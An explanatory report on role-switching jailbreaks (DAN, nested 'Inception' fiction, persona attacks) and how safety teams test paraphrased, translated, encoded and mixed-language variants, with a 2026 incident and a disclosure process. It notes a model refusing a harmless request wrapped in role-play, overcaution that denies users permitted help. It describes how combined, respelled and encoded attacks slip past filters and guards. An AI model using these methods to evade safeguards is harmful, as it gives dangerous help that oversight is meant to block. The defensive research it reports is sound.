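# Closing a Jailbreak Category After an Incident: Testing Paraphrased, Translated and Encoded Variants of a Role-Switching Attack

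## What is a role-switching attack, and what would it mean to close the whole category?

A role-switching attack gets a language model to answer as someone other than its normal assistant self, so that it gives help it would otherwise refuse. The attacker may assign the model a character who has no rules, put the request inside a story, or write text that appears to come from a more trusted speaker. Role-switching is one kind of jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to prevent. Such prompts have circulated since shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

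When someone reports a jailbreak prompt that works, the company running the model can block that prompt alone or try to block the whole attack class, meaning every input that succeeds for the same underlying reason, whatever its wording, language or encoding. Blocking the class is a much larger job because the team has to run a variant sweep. This involves making paraphrases, translations and encoded versions of the reported prompt that keep its method and purpose, then testing many of them against the model and its safeguards. No published study follows one role-switching incident from first report to closure. The available evidence is spread across benchmarks, incidents that companies and security bodies have disclosed, and tests of safeguards in live products.

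### The layers of protection

A raw language model will continue any text. Developers train it further on conversations so that it plays a single part, the assistant, and teach it to decline requests they consider dangerous. Much of this refusal training relies on human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Developers then add guards, which are separate classifiers that read the model's inputs, outputs, or both, and block what they classify as harmful. Finally, they monitor past use for patterns of abuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post that followed the suspension of the company's newest model over a reported jailbreak, calls this "defense in depth", meaning that each layer has holes but an attacker has to get through every layer.

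Each message a model receives also carries a label for its source, which determines how much authority the message has. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, messages from OpenAI outrank those from the developer of an application, which outrank those from the user. The assistant's own earlier messages, the output of tools and quoted text have no authority. The spec's root rules outrank every message, so a user should not be able to override them by confusing the model into playing a different persona. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the document.

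### The forms the attack takes

The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, a prompt in which users told ChatGPT repeatedly and at length that it was now a character free of its maker's rules. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them by similarity of wording. The earliest and most widely spread group contained the original DAN and its close copies. It surfaced on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants began to appear on other forums and chat servers about a month later. Prompts in other groups added a pretend developer mode, a pair of characters who contradict each other, or a fictional world with the instructions hidden inside it.

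An attacker can also nest one fiction inside another, a pattern called "Inception" in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a warning from the CERT Coordination Center, a US body that catalogues software flaws. The attacker asks the model to imagine a scenario, then sets a second scenario within it where the model answers as though it had no guardrails. Almost the same wording worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The CERT Coordination Center rated the flaw as low in severity on its own and worried more about its reach. DeepSeek, in the only vendor statement attached to the warning, replied that this was a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. DeepSeek may well be right about its architecture, but filtering that script on one service doesn't fix a weakness shared by eight products from different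 companies.

Other attacks disguise who is speaking instead of changing the assistant's character. A user's message can contain text made to look like a system instruction, or like an earlier reply in which the assistant agreed to help. The message is still labeled as the user's, so a model that relied on labels would not be fooled. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models rely largely on style. They built probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to identify which speaker it attributes a piece of text to. They trained the probes on passages that were identical except for their labels. When they then ran the probes on text whose style and label disagreed, text that sounded like a trusted speaker registered as that speaker.

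*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identified a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how far the current persona has moved from the trained default. Pushing a model along that direction changed how readily it took on other characters and how often persona-based jailbreaks succeeded. Findings like these are the best reason to treat role-switching attacks as a class rather than as unrelated tricks. They also suggest that the class has at least two causes, persona drift and the model's misidentification of who is speaking, and that fixing one may not fix the other.

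### Where legitimate role-play ends

None of these elements is suspicious in itself. People ask models to play tutors, job interviewers and villains. Novelists put stories inside stories. A support engineer may paste in a chat log, complete with system and assistant turns, and ask what went wrong. A persona may relax some of the model's defaults, but it may not lift a root rule. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a realistic pirate, which lifts the default against swearing.

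That distinction is hard to apply to prompts in practice. When Shen and colleagues mapped their collection of prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreak prompts were close to ordinary requests for games and stories, many of which also ask the model to play a character. The researchers warned that this makes the two hard to separate by meaning alone.

Suppose a user asks the model to play a retired shoplifter who is training the staff of a small shop. OpenAI wants its models to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting, but to tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for. A thief could use the same list, which OpenAI calls "not ideal" but accepts because the alternative is to withhold any knowledge that could be misused. Here the persona and framing turn a refusal into an answer, just as they do in an attack, but the model is right to answer as long as the character describes methods only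 in general. If he starts giving detailed instructions, the answer is no longer acceptable, even though the character and story haven't changed. For more serious subjects, such as the quantities and temperatures for making methamphetamine, no context justifies an answer.

### Counting successes and mistakes

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge marks as having produced the forbidden help. This rate depends heavily on what the judge counts as success. Shen and colleagues required an actual answer to the question, so they counted a reply that explained what a botnet is, without steps for building one, as a failed attack.

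They also put every question to the models without a jailbreak, as a control that shows how much the jailbreaks added. On GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, plain questions succeeded 41% of the time on average across 13 forbidden topics, partly because the model answered nearly everything about political lobbying. Jailbreak prompts raised the average to 69%. For illegal activity, where the model mostly resisted plain questions, they raised the rate from 5% to 52%, and the best prompt reached 100%.

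A developer can always lower the attack success rate by refusing more requests, but this produces more false positives, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its guards to stop a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones get through. The bluntest remedy for role-switching would be to forbid role-play altogether, but *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues, 2026) points out that people widely use role-play to get answers that are better written, more accurate and closer to what they intended. An attack success rate is therefore of little use for judging a fix unless the false-positive rate is reported with it.

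Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers across many different requests, even in unrelated fields, and gives DAN as an example. A narrow jailbreak works for one request or a few. Anthropic applies "universal" within a single field, so a jailbreak that unlocks a wide range of cyberattack abilities would count even if it did nothing for chemistry. The company also recognises a minor grade for jailbreaks that reach only into the safety margin. Breadth is one of four axes in Anthropic's draft severity scale. The others are how much the attacker gains, how much effort a working attack takes, and how easily someone could find the technique.

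A jailbreak's breadth is the number of forbidden requests it unlocks, while the size of its attack class is the number of different inputs that exploit the same weakness. DAN was universal, yet a simple text match could have stopped its original wording. A narrow jailbreak could have thousands of working paraphrases.

### Four levels of closure

A company that announces it has closed a jailbreak may mean any of four things, and they call for very different evidence.

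| Level | What no longer works | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The reported text, word for word | The stored prompt fails on repeated runs, and keeps failing on later versions |
| Template | The same script with new wording, names or requests | Low success on variants that played no part in building the fix |
| Mechanism | Any input that exploits the same weakness | Low success on role-switching attacks of unfamiliar design, including those of attackers who study the fix |
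| Outcome | The forbidden help, by any route | Low success across every known kind of jailbreak, under long expert attack |

At the prompt level, the work is mostly storing the attack and rerunning it on every new version of the model or its guards, which software engineers call regression testing. One refusal proves little, because the model can answer the same prompt differently on another try. Shen and colleagues asked each question five times for every prompt.

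Their study also contains the clearest example of a fix that worked on the prompts people were using but failed when the template changed. Prompts from the main groups succeeded 67% of the time on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, but only 10% on average on the November version. The rate for plain questions hardly changed. The new version even refused to add one plus one when the question was placed inside a known jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against the jailbreak prompts themselves, regardless of the question.

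Then they reworded the prompts. Translating them into Chinese and back raised the average from 10% to 34%. Having a language model rewrite them raised it to between 36% and 38%, and adding typing errors to 5% of the words raised it to 39%. The best single prompt rose from 48% to 86%. On average, fewer than ten rewordings of a prompt were enough to beat its original score. A team that had tested only the prompts in circulation would have seen a large and real improvement but missed most of the weakness that rewording exposed. Template-level claims therefore need to be tested on held-out variants, which the team does not use to build the fix. A figure such as the one Anthropic gave in June 2026, that a new guard blocks one reported technique in over 99% of cases, covers only the kinds of cases that were tested.

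The mechanism is harder to close, and for personas the record from 2023 to 2025 is poor. Collu and colleagues tested 40 forbidden requests on several models by having them play characters with elaborate life stories. Unlike DAN, these characters came with no instruction to ignore the rules. Their described traits led the models to comply, so a filter tuned to DAN's phrases would not catch them.

| Model | Requests that produced dangerous information |
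|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 38 of 40 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 40 of 40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39 of 40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 40 of 40 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2 of 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 2 |

Without a persona, GPT-3.5-turbo had refused 39 of the 40 requests and Gemini-1.5-flash had refused them all. Some individual persona attacks were fixed in this period, but the general method still worked. When Collu and colleagues tried to reproduce an older persona attack from another research group, the model flagged its prompts every time.

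These counts somewhat overstate the attack's success. On the two later GPT models, the researchers tried each request 20 times and counted it as a success if any attempt worked. They also counted answers that came with a warning. Most of the models were small, inexpensive versions, and two requests are weak evidence for any conclusion about the newest pair. The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack in December 2023 and received no reply, so there is no sign that either company tried to fix this particular attack. The results show that the weakness remained after fixes aimed at other prompts, but not how well a fix aimed at the weakness itself would have worked. Testing that requires an adaptive attacker, someone who observes the fix and changes the attack to get around it.

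Outcome-level closure means blocking the harmful answer whether or not the attack uses role-switching. OpenAI states this principle when it tells its models to treat forbidden content written backwards, in cipher or in another language as the same content. A guard on the output can enforce part of this, because the harmful answer has to appear there whichever character the model is playing. But the guard has to act before the user sees the answer. In five of 20 attempts at one request, Collu and colleagues saw DeepSeek's service display the dangerous answer before replacing it with a refusal, so a user could have read or copied it.

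Nobody has reached this level, and Anthropic suspects that no provider currently can. CNAS gives a reason that applies to machine learning in general. A model learns the boundary between answering and refusing from examples, and because no model generalises perfectly from them, some harmful inputs will always fall on the wrong side. A developer can still make those inputs rare and hard to find. An honest outcome-level claim therefore gives a success rate, along with how long skilled people attacked the system and how many legitimate requests it refused.

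## Why does a fix for one prompt miss its paraphrases, translations and encoded versions?

Refusal training and guards both depend on examples of what to block. A variant works when it differs enough from those examples to avoid triggering the safeguard, but the model can still interpret the request. Rewording, translation and encoding change a prompt in different ways, so a fix for one often doesn't stop the others.

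### Two failures of safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two failures, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things. It learns to predict ordinary text, to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests, and learning to refuse doesn't erase the other habits. In the method behind OpenAI's early instruction-following models, training tries to maximise roughly this quantity:

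reward from human ratings − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The developer chooses the weights β and γ. A refusal can earn a high reward, but the other two terms pull the model back towards its old behaviour. An attacker can therefore look for prompts where refusing would be a bad answer by every standard except safety.

A role switch creates that situation. DAN contained many instructions for playing the character, so refusing meant disobeying them. It also told the model to begin its reply with the character's name. After a reply opens in the voice of someone who helps with anything, a refusal is unlikely to follow. Wei and colleagues tested the effect of the opening separately. GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to 22% of 32 harmful requests when it had to begin with an enthusiastic agreement, and to 6% when it had to begin with a plain greeting.

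Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model's general abilities cover more kinds of input than its safety training does. The model acquires those abilities from a huge range of text, including many languages and common computer encodings, whereas safety training uses a much smaller and less varied set of examples. The model can therefore learn to process a format without training on any refusals in it. When a harmful request arrives in that format, the model interprets and follows it because the input doesn't resemble anything it was trained to refuse.

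A role switch mainly exploits the competing objectives, while translation and encoding mainly exploit the gap in coverage. An attacker can exploit both at once. Wei and colleagues tried several simple techniques alone and together.

| Attack | Forbidden answers, GPT-4 | Forbidden answers, Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 3% | 0% |
| Reply must open with agreement | 22% | 0% |
| Reply must avoid the usual words of refusal | 25% | 16% |
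| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| Agreement, word ban and encoding combined | 56% | 66% |
| AIM, a public role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |

On both models, the combination worked more often than any of its parts alone. The results for Claude v1.3 also suggest that fixing only one weakness leaves a model open to other attacks. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained this model against harmful role-play. Of the four public role-play prompts they tried, three never worked on it and one worked on 9% of requests. But encoding alone worked on 38%, and for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the study's 28 attacks succeeded.

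These models date from 2023, and the evidence for the two causes is indirect because the researchers couldn't inspect the training data. Still, the account explains why a patch built from one role-switching prompt has such a narrow effect. The patch teaches the model to refuse text like that prompt, but the conflict between obeying and refusing remains, and a new story can exploit it. The patch also adds no examples of refusal in other languages or encodings.

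### Rewording the attack

The simplest way to block a reported prompt is a phrase filter, which compares each message with a list of known strings and patterns. The filter doesn't analyze meaning, so an attacker only has to avoid the listed words. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, tested a filter with eight patterns covering phrases from DAN, pretend developer modes and other familiar attacks. On a first set of 17 attack prompts, it stopped all six jailbreaks and both system-prompt leaks, attacks that get a model to reveal its operator's hidden instructions. It had no effect on the other nine, which tested for different weaknesses.

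Maiorano then tested a larger set of 60 attack templates. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each, with instructions to keep the intent and avoid the original trigger words. The filter blocked 20% of the original jailbreak templates but only 5% of their paraphrases. For system-prompt leaks, the block rate fell from 25% to zero.

The low starting rates matter as much as the drops. Before any rewording, a filter that had stopped all six jailbreaks in the first set stopped only four of the 20 jailbreak templates in the larger one. The samples are small, however. The figure for leaks is based on two blocked templates out of eight, and the 95% confidence interval for the block rate on the original jailbreak templates runs from 8% to 42%.

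Four of the five targets were also small programs that returned scripted replies, with no language model behind them. The fifth placed Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same filter, and its block rates were identical. Maiorano concluded that the model's own safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But the test counted a prompt as blocked only if the reply contained a stock refusal phrase or the server returned an error, so it would have missed any refusal that Gemini worded differently. The experiment is good evidence about phrase filters but only weak evidence about complete products. Shen and colleagues' test on GPT-3.5 is better evidence for a live model, and it found that rewording made known prompts work far more often.

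A guard trained on labelled examples can still change its verdict when a text is reworded, although it should do better than one that matches fixed strings. It learns whatever features happen to separate the safe examples from the unsafe ones, and some of those are matters of style. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six openly available guards from Meta, IBM and Google. They reworded responses that a language model had written, kept the versions that an automated judge considered equivalent, and checked whether any of them changed the guard's verdict. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, so it classed a polite refusal as unsafe. The word "unsafe" may have been enough to lower the score.

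The guards were least stable on responses they had confidently marked unsafe, where stability mattered most. Between 36% and 75% of these responses, depending on the guard, had at least one paraphrase that the guard marked safe. Fewer than 1% of the responses confidently marked safe flipped the other way. These figures measure consistency, not accuracy, so some of the flips may have corrected a false alarm. The researchers reworded responses rather than prompts, so their result is most relevant to guards that check a model's output.

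When Pinneri and Louizos rewrote responses in unusual styles, such as legal prose and pirate talk, the share of confidently safe responses whose verdict flipped rose from 0.06% to 18.9% on one of IBM's guards. A guard that reacts to style can therefore block a harmless paraphrase as well as miss a harmful one. Training the guards on generated paraphrases made their verdicts more consistent, but less reliably for styles they hadn't seen.

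### Translating the attack

In 2023, one of the easiest ways around a refusal was to translate the question into a low-resource language, meaning one with little text on the web for models to learn from. Deng and colleagues recorded harmful answers from GPT-3.5 to 83% of prompts in Kiswahili. Mismatched generalisation explains this well. The model had learned enough Kiswahili to understand the question, but its safety training had concentrated on English.

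Simple translation has since become much less effective. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) put questions from the same collection to seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek's model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili). Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were small enough to be due to chance.

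The fall from 83% probably overstates the improvement. Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 questions that machine translation had handled best, and they sent each question on its own. Deng and colleagues had also combined their questions with a malicious instruction, so the change of test may explain part of the difference. The newer models were also fairly small or already a year or two old when the study appeared in May 2026.

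Translation usually weakened the attack when Marx and Dunaiski spread each harmful request over several messages. Depending on the model, the attack succeeded 53% to 84% of the time in English, 42% to 71% in Kiswahili, and 22% to 58% in isiXhosa and isiZulu. This was apparently because the machine translations were poor. Attacks in isiXhosa and isiZulu also drew more irrelevant or garbled replies, and across languages the success rate rose closely in line with translation quality.

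Native speakers then corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation. The attacks' success rate rose from 46% to 58% in isiXhosa and from 49% to 62% in isiZulu. Marx and Dunaiski took this as confirmation that bad translation had made the attacks less successful. But human attackers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where nothing needed translating, so much of the gain may have come from people adapting to the model's replies. When a translated attack fails, that doesn't prove the safeguards work in that language, because the model may have misunderstood the attack.

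Good translation can weaken a role switch too. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) gave 363 attack scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni in English and Mexican Spanish. Two native speakers translated the prompts and a third checked them. Role-play was the most effective type of attack in English and lost the most effectiveness in Spanish, where its odds of success were 0.45 times the English odds. At that ratio, an attack that worked 40% of the time in English would work about 23% of the time in Spanish.

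The effect varied by model. Across all types of attack, the success rate moved as follows.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Pixtral Large | 50.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2% | 35.6% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, so testing only in English would have misidentified the most vulnerable model for Spanish-speaking users. Separate panels of nine people rated the English and Spanish answers, and a more lenient Spanish panel could account for lower scores in Spanish. But leniency alone wouldn't explain why Qwen Omni's score rose. An attack counted as successful if a rater considered the answer even mildly harmful, which is a low threshold.

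Ford and colleagues argue that role-play works through patterns of persuasion that the models learned mostly in English, so the same story is less effective in Spanish. This fits the two causes that Wei and colleagues described. Translation may take a request outside the model's safety training, which helps the attacker, but it may also weaken the effect of the fictional instructions. The net effect would then depend on whether the model had learned its safety behavior or its response to fictional instructions less well in the new language. This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate these effects. Ford and colleagues also accept that some prompts may have become less persuasive in translation because they were not originally written in Spanish.

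Translation doesn't consistently strengthen or weaken other kinds of attack either. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied AI shopping agents that read false claims planted in product listings. This is prompt injection, in which an outsider hides text in material the model reads, rather than role-switching. Their attack steered the agent to a more expensive product 80.6% of the time in English, 44.4% in Russian, and 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese. A company can't infer from its English result whether a translated attack will be stronger or weaker.

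### Mixing languages and spellings

Many people write in more than one language at once, or spell English words by ear. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text, reports that models behave less safely when languages are mixed. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025) measured this in *Haet Bhasha aur Diskrimineshun* with 460 harmful prompts. They mixed Hindi into English, then respelled sensitive words without changing how they sounded. They also added role-play templates, most of them already public.

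| Form of the prompt | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| English, no role-play | 10% | 6% |
| Mixed Hindi and English, no role-play | 25% | 34% |
| Mixed and respelled, no role-play | 50% | 63% |
| Mixed and respelled, with AIM | 4% | 21% |
| Mixed and respelled, with an "opposite mode" role | 14% | 1% |
| Mixed and respelled, with a newly written role | 18% | 2% |

Mixing and respelling alone made the attack much stronger. Some of the increase may have come from the procedure for making the mixed prompts, which also turned direct questions into hypothetical scenarios. Adding a role then sharply reduced the attack's success. Aswal and Jaiswal suggest that these two models reacted to the template itself, whatever language the request was in. On two other models, Gemma and Mistral, role-play templates raised success to between 80% and 98%.

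This complicates the 2023 finding that combined attacks are stronger. Combining attacks helps when it exploits two separate weaknesses, but a familiar role-play script can also trigger a safeguard that would have missed the respelled request alone. A team closing a role-switching attack could therefore be misled when the model refuses the full combined prompt. The script may have triggered the refusal, while the respelled request would still work without it.

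Aswal and Jaiswal also studied why respelling works. A language model splits text into tokens, short pieces such as words or parts of words. A common word may be a single token, while an unfamiliar spelling of it breaks into several fragments. The researchers estimated how much each token in a prompt contributed to Llama 3's refusal. Words such as "hate" had a strong effect in English prompts and when the surrounding text was partly Hindi. After respelling, the fragments had little effect, although the model could usually still interpret the prompt correctly. They chose examples where respelling had already helped the attack, so the analysis explains those successes but doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

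### Encoding and the gap between guard and model

An encoded version rewrites text using a reversible rule, such as a standard computer format or a character substitution. It can get past a guard that would immediately detect the original request.

A fix can miss encoded versions partly because a company may run its guard model on every message, so it usually chooses a small, fast one to limit cost. The main model is larger and has more time to work on each request. When encoded text arrives, the guard may fail to decode it and find nothing that resembles a harmful request, while the main model can recover the meaning and answer.

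Wei and colleagues tested encoded requests on GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4. 91% of GPT-3.5's responses were unclear, mostly because it couldn't understand the input. GPT-4 could read the same encoding, and it gave forbidden answers to 34% of the requests. A model with GPT-3.5's abilities guarding GPT-4 couldn't have judged most of these encoded requests. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect.

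In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in commercial products. Encoded attacks succeeded on chat services from Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, while ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI resisted them. The resistant services often began to produce harmful text and then removed it, which suggests that they also checked the output.

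Output checks help because they don't require the guard to understand the attack. But they fail in the same way if the answer is also in an encoding the guard can't read. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, encoding only the request worked 9% of the time, encoding only the answer worked 6%, and encoding both worked 34%. An output guard therefore must be able to read every format in which the main model can write a useful answer.

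An encoding can also be too difficult for the main model. With one letter-substitution scheme, 62% of GPT-4's responses and 91% of Claude v1.3's were unclear. An encoded attack works only if the main model can read it and the safeguards can't. A variant that fails today because the model produces nonsense may therefore work on its successor, even if nobody has weakened the safeguards.

Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways*, expect this problem to grow as models become more capable. In their tests on three sizes of Llama 3.1, the larger models handled encoded messages better but were less safe when the messages were harmful. The trend won't hold if safeguards improve at the same pace. The decline of simple translation attacks since 2023 suggests that safety training can catch up once developers know about a gap.

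### Blocking wordings that nobody has listed

Goldstein and colleagues treat paraphrases, translations and encoded versions as part of one very large set. Let *x* be the reported prompt, *P(x)* the set of all inputs that mean the same thing to the model, and *B* the set of inputs that the safeguards block. The attacks that still work come from the part of *P(x)* outside *B*. Blocking the reported prompt adds *x* to *B*, but to close the attack class, a team would have to block every input in *P(x)*.

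No team can block every version of an attack by listing them all. If a prompt has 20 words and each could take any of three forms without changing the meaning, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions, even before anyone changes the sentence order, language or encoding. Models limit input length, so the set is finite, but it is still far too large to write down or test. Goldstein and colleagues also cite earlier work by Glukhov and colleagues, who derived an impossibility result for blocking every semantically equivalent attack.

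This argument is decisive against lists of prompts but much weaker against classifiers, which can cover a huge set of prompts without listing them. For example, a rule that blocks every message containing a certain word applies to billions of messages. To cover an attack class, a classifier needs some property that the attacks share and legitimate requests lack. This works only if such a property exists and the classifier can detect it in text it has never seen.

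In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) offer some reason to think it might. They studied why an attack made for one model often works on another. They applied 33 jailbreak methods from a standard benchmark to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attack prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open models. A language model scored how helpful and harmful each answer was.

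They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented text internally. They ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the internal activity each prompt produced. They then linked each prompt to the 100 others with the most similar activity. The similarity of two models was the number of links they had in common, divided by the number of links that appeared in either. A score of 1 would mean that both models had exactly the same links.

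Attacks that were strong on one model were more likely to work on another if the two had similar internal representations, and no highly similar pair showed weak transfer. Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless questions, which in one case raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. After this training, attacks that worked on the imitating model were more likely to work on the model it had copied, even though the imitating model had never seen the other's answers to harmful requests.

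The researchers concluded that safety training's failure to cover unfamiliar inputs only partly explains why jailbreaks succeed. They think the attacks also exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text. If so, inputs that look very different might have a similar effect inside the model, and a defence could look for that effect instead of the wording. For role-switching attacks, a more specific candidate to monitor is the persona direction described in *The Assistant Axis*, which tracks how far the model has moved from its assistant character. Monitoring the main model's internal activity would also avoid part of the guard's decoding problem, since the model has to work out what an encoded request means before it can answer it.

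But that is an inference from a narrower experiment, in which Angell and colleagues followed the same prompts across different models. They didn't show that all the paraphrases and translations of one attack produce a common internal signal in a single model, or that a classifier could separate that signal from ordinary role-play. Similar models may also share gaps in their safety training, which would help attacks transfer for the reason Wei and colleagues gave, although the imitation experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. Angell and colleagues favour a classifier outside the main model as the remedy, but it would still have to be capable enough to interpret its input.

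A safeguard can also generalise from the wrong property. Claude v1.3 resisted almost every role-play attack attempt by Wei and colleagues, so its safety training had probably generalised beyond a list of prompts. But it also refused a harmless request when the researchers put it inside the same role-play prompts.

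## What does a safety team do between the report and the fix?

A jailbreak report may contain little more than one prompt and the answer it produced. That is enough to block the prompt, but not to judge how serious the attack is or which variants might also work. CNAS has proposed a government process for handling such reports, and Anthropic has made public commitments about its own. Together they suggest roughly this sequence:

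1. Take in the report and reproduce the attack.
2. Check whether the answer gives an attacker real help.
3. Compare it with what weaker models provide.
4. Score the severity.
5. Form a hypothesis about why the attack worked.
6. Put a temporary measure in place if the attack is severe enough.
7. Build and test a lasting fix.
8. Tell the reporter, other developers and, in serious cases, the government.

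Neither organisation spells out the fifth step. But CNAS wants the government to reproduce each attack "and its variants", and choosing the variants requires some idea of the cause.

The best public record of such a response comes from the Claude Fable 5 incident of June and July 2026. The developer and an outside expert both described the attack, and the government's reaction put the response under unusual scrutiny. However, this was not a role-switching attack, as it involved no character, story or imitation of a trusted speaker.

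### The Fable 5 incident

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shared an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was open to the public, so it had much stronger safeguards. Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way around them.

On June 12, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The directive arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison, whose script was querying the model about once a minute, recorded the first failure at 9:59pm (Willison, 2026).

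The fullest account of the attack comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in how companies handle reports of software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (2026), she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with published flaws and new code with flaws planted in it. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but complied when the researchers then asked it to fix the code. They turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs, which took several manual steps.

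In Anthropic's slightly more serious description, the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two accounts may describe the same output, since a script that tests a repair often has to trigger the original flaw.

The government published little of its reasoning. CNAS reports that the administration described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" and acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* (2026), officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. That is a reasonable inference about who could use the technique, but it doesn't show how much they would gain.

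Anthropic called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak and said that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases. Moussouris argued that the model had done legitimate defence work, so there was no bypass to fix. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1 with a new classifier.

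### Receiving and reproducing a report

Someone who finds an attack first needs somewhere to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties that paid outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement to take part.

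After the Fable 5 incident, Anthropic opened a separate programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the developer of Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on feedback buttons in its products, which don't let users describe the method or follow what happens next. SpaceXAI directs reports to an email address. Barton-Cooper sent a universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

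Gleave leads an organisation that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself. Both want developers to pay more attention to outside testers, but their descriptions of the programmes are specific enough to check. Someone who finds a new role-switching script may therefore have nowhere suitable to report it, especially if it gets a model to help with something other than cyberattacks or weapons.

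Once a report arrives, the team has to reproduce the attack. It needs the full conversation, the model version and any settings or tools the reporter used, because a small difference in any of these can change the result. It also has to run the attack several times, because the model's answers vary from run to run.

A verbal description isn't enough for this. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company had to work from a report it believed was the basis for the directive. The number of reports was also unclear. CNAS mentions researchers at Amazon and several other companies, CyberScoop mentions Amazon and one other researcher, and Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

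Stored conversations can also help a team investigate. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can study and mitigate jailbreaks, though it acknowledges that the policy harms its relations with customers. A team with such records can look for earlier uses of a reported technique and see how other people worded it, which gives the team real variants to test as well as invented ones.

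### Does the answer help an attacker?

A model that abandons its usual character may still give an answer that is vague, wrong or available in textbooks. The team therefore needs a subject expert to check whether the answer would work and how much effort it would save an attacker. In its draft severity scale, Anthropic lowers the score if a technique produces many outputs and only an expert could tell which ones work, because the attacker would still need that expertise.

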